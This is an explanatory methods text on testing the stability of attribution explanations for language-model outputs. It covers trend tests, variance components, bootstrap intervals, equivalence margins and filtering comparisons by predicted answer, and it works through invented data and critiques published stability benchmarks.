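In the invented data, the average score rises with temperature for prompts A, C and D, but for prompt B it rises and then falls slightly. Whether this counts as evidence of a trend depends on how the researcher combines the prompts.

| Analysis | rho | Two-sided p |
|---|---|---|
| Correlate temperature with all 12 averages | 0.21 | about 0.5 |
| Average over the prompts, then correlate | 1 | 0.33 |
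| Rank within each prompt, then combine | 0.875 | 0.014 |

The test in the top row misses the trend because the differences between prompts hide it. The test in the middle row reduces the data to three points, which cannot give a low p-value however consistent the prompts are. The bottom row is Page's trend test, which compares each prompt only with itself.

SciPy's *page_trend_test* sets out the steps. For each prompt, rank the temperatures from the lowest average score to the highest, then add up the ranks that each temperature receives. Here the sums are 4, 9 and 11. Multiply each sum by its place in the predicted order and add the results:

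L = 4 × 1 + 9 × 2 + 11 × 3 = 55

If temperature had no effect, all six orders of each prompt's three averages would be equally likely, which gives 6⁴ = 1,296 combinations for the four prompts. Nine of them have an L of at least 55, so the p-value for a rise is 9/1,296, or 0.007. A stability check should also count a fall as a failure, so the two-sided p-value is twice that, or 0.014.

L contains the same information as the average of the per-prompt rhos, which are 1, 0.5, 1 and 1. With five temperatures, an average of about 0.22 in either direction is significant at the 5% level if there are 20 prompts, but with a single prompt only a rho of 1 or −1 is significant.

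The researcher should average over seeds before ranking, because treating the 200 combinations of prompt and seed as separate cases would count each prompt ten times. A few prompts with unusual drifts could then produce a significant result that other prompts wouldn't show. Alternatively, the researcher can run a permutation test on the scores themselves. The test shuffles the temperature labels within each prompt many times and counts how often the average change between the lowest and highest temperatures is at least as large as the observed change. Unlike a test on ranks, it accounts for the size of the change.

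Page's test can give a significant result even when there is no steady trend. Stadler (2017), in *The Page test is not a trend test*, simulated ten conditions in which the first always scored lowest and the rest were in random order. The test was significant in about half of the simulations with four replications and in 88% with ten. In another simulation, the scores jumped upwards after the third condition and then fell steadily, yet the test still showed a significant increase 99% of the time. A score that stays constant up to a temperature of 1.0 and jumps at 1.5 could also give a significant result, so a report should always include the average score at each temperature with the p-value.

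### Variance components

A variance-components model estimates how much each source contributes to the spread of the scores. For regenerated text, the model is

score = overall mean + prompt + temperature + prompt × temperature + seed noise

The prompt × temperature interaction captures drifts that differ from prompt to prompt. Each source has a mean square, which is its sum of squared deviations divided by its degrees of freedom (3, 2, 6 and 12 here). Part of each mean square comes from sources lower in the table, so the calculation subtracts that part, then divides the remainder by the number of scores per prompt (6), per temperature (8) or per combination (2).

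| Source | Mean square | Calculation | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 4,272 | (4,272 − 13.3)/6 | 710 |
| Temperature | 98.7 | (98.7 − 13.3)/8 | 10.7 |
| Prompt × temperature | 13.3 | (13.3 − 9.3)/2 | 2.0 |
| Seed noise | 9.3 | 9.3 | 9.3 |

The seed noise is 2 at the lowest temperature, 8 at the middle one and 18 at the highest, so it is better to report these values as well as their average of 9.3. Researchers usually set negative estimates to zero.

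If explainer seed is treated as a separate factor, the statistical model needs terms for seed, prompt × seed and temperature × seed. With only one score per combination, the three-way interaction between prompt, temperature and seed cannot be separated from the remaining noise. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (2026), a study of AI decisions about complaints, has the same limitation in a four-factor design. Scoring each combination twice would separate the two, provided the scores still vary randomly once the seed is fixed.

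Researchers who include rewordings should nest them within their prompts, because the third paraphrase of one prompt is unrelated to the third paraphrase of another. *Brittlebench* (2026) uses this nested structure. According to the paper, its wording component also includes random sampling noise, so it is an upper limit on the effect of wording.

The temperature component needs a different interpretation from the others. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) treats prompts as a random sample but temperature as a "dose" that the researcher chooses. The 10.7 applies to the three chosen temperatures, and a wider range would probably give a larger number. The component can still detect a U-shaped effect that a trend test would miss.

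These estimates can guide the next experiment. The standard error of the difference between the averages at two temperatures is

SE = √(2 × (interaction / prompts + noise / (prompts × seeds)))

With 200 runs at each temperature, the invented variances give these results:

| Prompts | Seeds | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40 | 0.95 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.54 |
| 100 | 2 | 0.37 |

A researcher who cares only about temperature should therefore use more prompts and fewer seeds. The full design uses ten seeds to measure the CVs and the rank agreement. Repeated runs also helped less than varied ones in Kishore's simulated ratings. Five runs of one wording with one model raised the reliability coefficient from 0.74 to 0.78, while four calls spread over two wordings and two models raised it to 0.88.

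Variance estimates from only a few prompts are very rough. Kishore estimated the variance between four prompt wordings at 0.053, with a 95% interval from 0.016 to 0.996. Messing recommends a small pilot study to find the largest sources of variance. On a safety benchmark, for example, the choice of judge and its interactions with items and prompts accounted for 73% of the variance, while temperature contributed almost nothing.

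### Why 1,000 tokens are not 1,000 observations

Token scores from a single text are not independent, because the tokens share a prompt, a topic and one random continuation. With the Influence Score, neighbouring tokens also share nearly all of the later outputs that their scores add up. An unusual continuation can therefore raise or lower all the scores together, so 1,000 token scores from one long text are not equivalent to a sample of 1,000.

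If the errors of any two tokens in a text have a correlation of r, then m tokens are worth

m / (1 + (m − 1) r)

independent ones when the researcher estimates an average. With r = 0.05, the 1,000 tokens are worth about 20, and no number of extra tokens from the same text could bring the total above 20. If the 1,000 tokens came from 20 independent texts of 50 tokens each, they would be worth about 290.

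An ordinary confidence interval ignores the error from the choice of prompt and judge, so it is too narrow. Messing found in simulations that its coverage gets worse as the number of items grows, because the interval keeps shrinking while this error stays the same.

The bootstrap avoids the problem if it resamples whole prompts. The researcher draws 20 prompts with replacement and keeps all 50 runs of each prompt, with all their tokens. The researcher then recalculates every statistic, repeats the procedure a few thousand times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* resampled its complaints this way and re-estimated every variance component each time.

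In the invented data, the average score rises between the lowest and highest temperatures by 4 on prompts A and B and by 10 on C and D, for an average rise of 7. A bootstrap sample of four prompts has an average rise of 4, 5.5, 7, 8.5 or 10, with probabilities of 1/16, 4/16, 6/16, 4/16 and 1/16, so the 95% interval runs from 4 to 10. This is too narrow because four prompts can't represent the variety of possible prompts. An interval based on the t distribution, which allows for the small sample, runs from 1.5 to 12.5. With 20 prompts, the two methods should agree much better.

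### Showing that temperature makes no difference

To claim that a score is insensitive to temperature, a researcher needs an equivalence test with a margin chosen in advance. The usual procedure is two one-sided tests at the 5% level, one against each end of the margin. This is equivalent to checking whether the whole 90% confidence interval lies within the margin.

Suppose the margin for rho is 0.3 in either direction. On the logarithmic scale used for the confidence intervals of the Mamba correlations, 0.3 becomes 0.31. The standard error of Spearman's rho on this scale is roughly √(1.06/(n − 3)), so even if the observed rho is exactly zero, the interval fits only if

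1.645 × √(1.06/(n − 3)) < 0.31

This requires about 33 independent points if the observed rho is exactly zero. It rarely will be, and an 80% chance of passing when there is truly no correlation takes nearly 100. With a margin of 0.1, the test would need almost 290 points even if the observed rho were zero. Goertzen and Cribbie, in *Detecting a lack of association*, also conclude that such tests need large and sometimes very large samples.

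If there is no trend, the full design has about a two-thirds chance of meeting the margin of 0.3. The average rho over 20 prompts then has a standard error of about 0.11, so the 90% interval extends about 0.19 on each side. The interval stays within the margin only if the observed average is within about 0.11 of zero.

A margin for the score itself would be more useful, because rho does not measure the size of a drift. Suppose a researcher working with the invented data had decided that a change below 5% doesn't matter. The 90% interval for the rise runs from 2.9 to 11.1 points, or from 4% to 16% of the average score at the lowest temperature. The increase is significant by Page's test, but it may be too small to matter, because the interval extends below 5%.

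### How many runs, and what cut-off

Ten seeds give only a rough estimate of the coefficient of variation (CV) for one token in one prompt. If the true CV is 10%, the standard error is 2.3 percentage points. Across 20 prompts that all had a true CV of 10%, the estimates would typically range from about 6% to 14%, so having the highest estimate isn't enough to show that a prompt is unstable. Combining the 20 prompts at one temperature reduces the standard error to about half a point, if their true CVs are similar.

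Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026), in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*, ran LIME, SHAP and a third explainer 50 times on each of 50 inputs from four tabular data sets, with random scores as a baseline. They measured how far apart the distributions of two features' scores were, from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). Fewer runs usually gave similar results, but on one data set, five runs made the features look more clearly separated than they were.

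Conti and colleagues count the top of a ranking as stable if its features are at least 0.9 apart, but they say that no cut-off is best for every purpose. Under their formula for normally distributed scores, a distance of 0.9 means that the two average scores differ by 2.7 standard deviations, so a single run puts the features in the wrong order about 3% of the time. At a cut-off of 0.5, the averages need to differ by only 0.9 standard deviations, and a single run can get the order wrong 27% of the time.

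A universal limit for the CV would be even harder to defend. If two tokens each have a CV of 10% and their average scores are 100 and 150, a single run almost never reverses their order. With averages of 100 and 105, it does so 36% of the time. The ICC thresholds for feature descriptions have a related weakness, because the ICC depends on how much the features differ. *Position* (2026) adds that a claim of stability should name the attribution method, just as a claim of statistical significance names the test, because results from one method do not establish stability in general.

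It makes sense to base the stability threshold on the decision the scores will inform. A researcher who plans to examine the top three tokens could require the same three to appear in 90% of runs. The 90% is still a judgement, but its meaning is clear enough for other people to disagree with it.

### Explanations of different answers

If the model answers "Paris" in one run and "a city in Europe" in another, a faithful explanation may well change too. A stability check therefore needs to separate comparisons between runs with the same answer from comparisons between runs with different answers.

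Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, compared only inputs with the same predicted class. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar (2026), in *Feature Attribution Stability Suite*, built a benchmark around this filter and also reported how many comparisons passed it. They altered about 70,000 images in five ways and scored an explanation's stability only if the classifier's top prediction stayed the same. The table shows the share of images that passed, averaged over four classifiers using the per-model figures in that paper's supplement.

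| Change to the image | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet | COCO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by 15 degrees | 35% | 55% | 58% |
| Random noise | 20% | 71% | 76% |
| Brightness raised by half | 2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| JPEG compression | under 0.1% | under 0.1% | 3% |
| Shift by 20 pixels | 0.2% | under 0.1% | under 0.1% |

Without the filter, nearly all the comparisons in the bottom three rows would have been between explanations of different predictions, so a low stability score there would have been weak evidence that the explanation method was unstable.

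The retention rates also reveal problems with the benchmark. Classifiers usually keep their prediction under random noise but almost never after JPEG compression, which is odd and may be due to a fault in the image processing. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar say that every condition kept at least 553 pairs, but a rate below 0.1% leaves fewer than ten of CIFAR-10's 10,000 images. They also report an average retention of 63.3% for ImageNet and 11.5% for CIFAR-10, but the ImageNet figure matches the average for rotation and noise alone, while the CIFAR-10 figure covers all five changes. Averaged over all five changes, ImageNet's retention would be about 25%.

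An unchanged prediction is weak evidence in some of these tests. For COCO, Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar gave each classifier a new 80-class output layer without further training, so the predicted class was probably arbitrary. For CIFAR-10, they kept output layers meant for the 1,000 ImageNet classes.

GradCAM was the most stable of the four methods they tested, and LIME the least. Their rank score is (rho + 1)/2, so 0.5 means no correlation. On ImageNet, GradCAM's 0.97 corresponds to a rho of 0.93, but LIME's 0.58, which they describe as comparatively well preserved, corresponds to only 0.16. They also compared the maps pixel by pixel without realigning them, so a map that followed a rotated object perfectly would lose points, just as a word does when a deletion changes its position. GradCAM's coarse maps, which have only 7 × 7 cells for three of the classifiers, are probably less affected.

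Requiring the model to keep the same top answer may not be strict enough, because its confidence can still change a lot. *Rethinking Robustness* (Kiourti, Singh and colleagues, 2025) compares explanations only if the predicted class stays the same and the model's raw score for that class stays within a set distance of the original. A small change to an image does not guarantee either condition. In one of the paper's examples, slight random noise changed the predicted class in about half of the altered images, and 20% more noise changed it in 85%.

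Filtering by predicted label can also make little difference. In the word-deletion study, BERT's most important word changed in 47.5% of all cases and in 47.1% of those with the same predicted label. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the instability comes from the explanations. They also wanted to rule out that the larger language models, with change rates of 8% to 15%, looked stable merely because they were very confident. Filtering by label cannot rule that out. If a model stays almost certain whichever word is deleted, many words tie at an importance of zero. The tie-breaking rule then picks the leftmost word, which may be the same in both texts.

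In the crossed design, the researcher can apply the filter to each combination of prompt and temperature. If seven of the ten runs answer "Paris" and the other three share a different answer, 24 of the 45 pairs match (21 with "Paris" and 3 with the other answer) and 21 do not. The results should include the share of matching pairs and the average rho for matching and non-matching pairs separately. Matching pairs will usually become rarer as temperature rises, and those that remain will come mostly from prompts that the model answers confidently. Comparisons across the five temperatures should therefore use only prompts that have enough matching pairs at each one.
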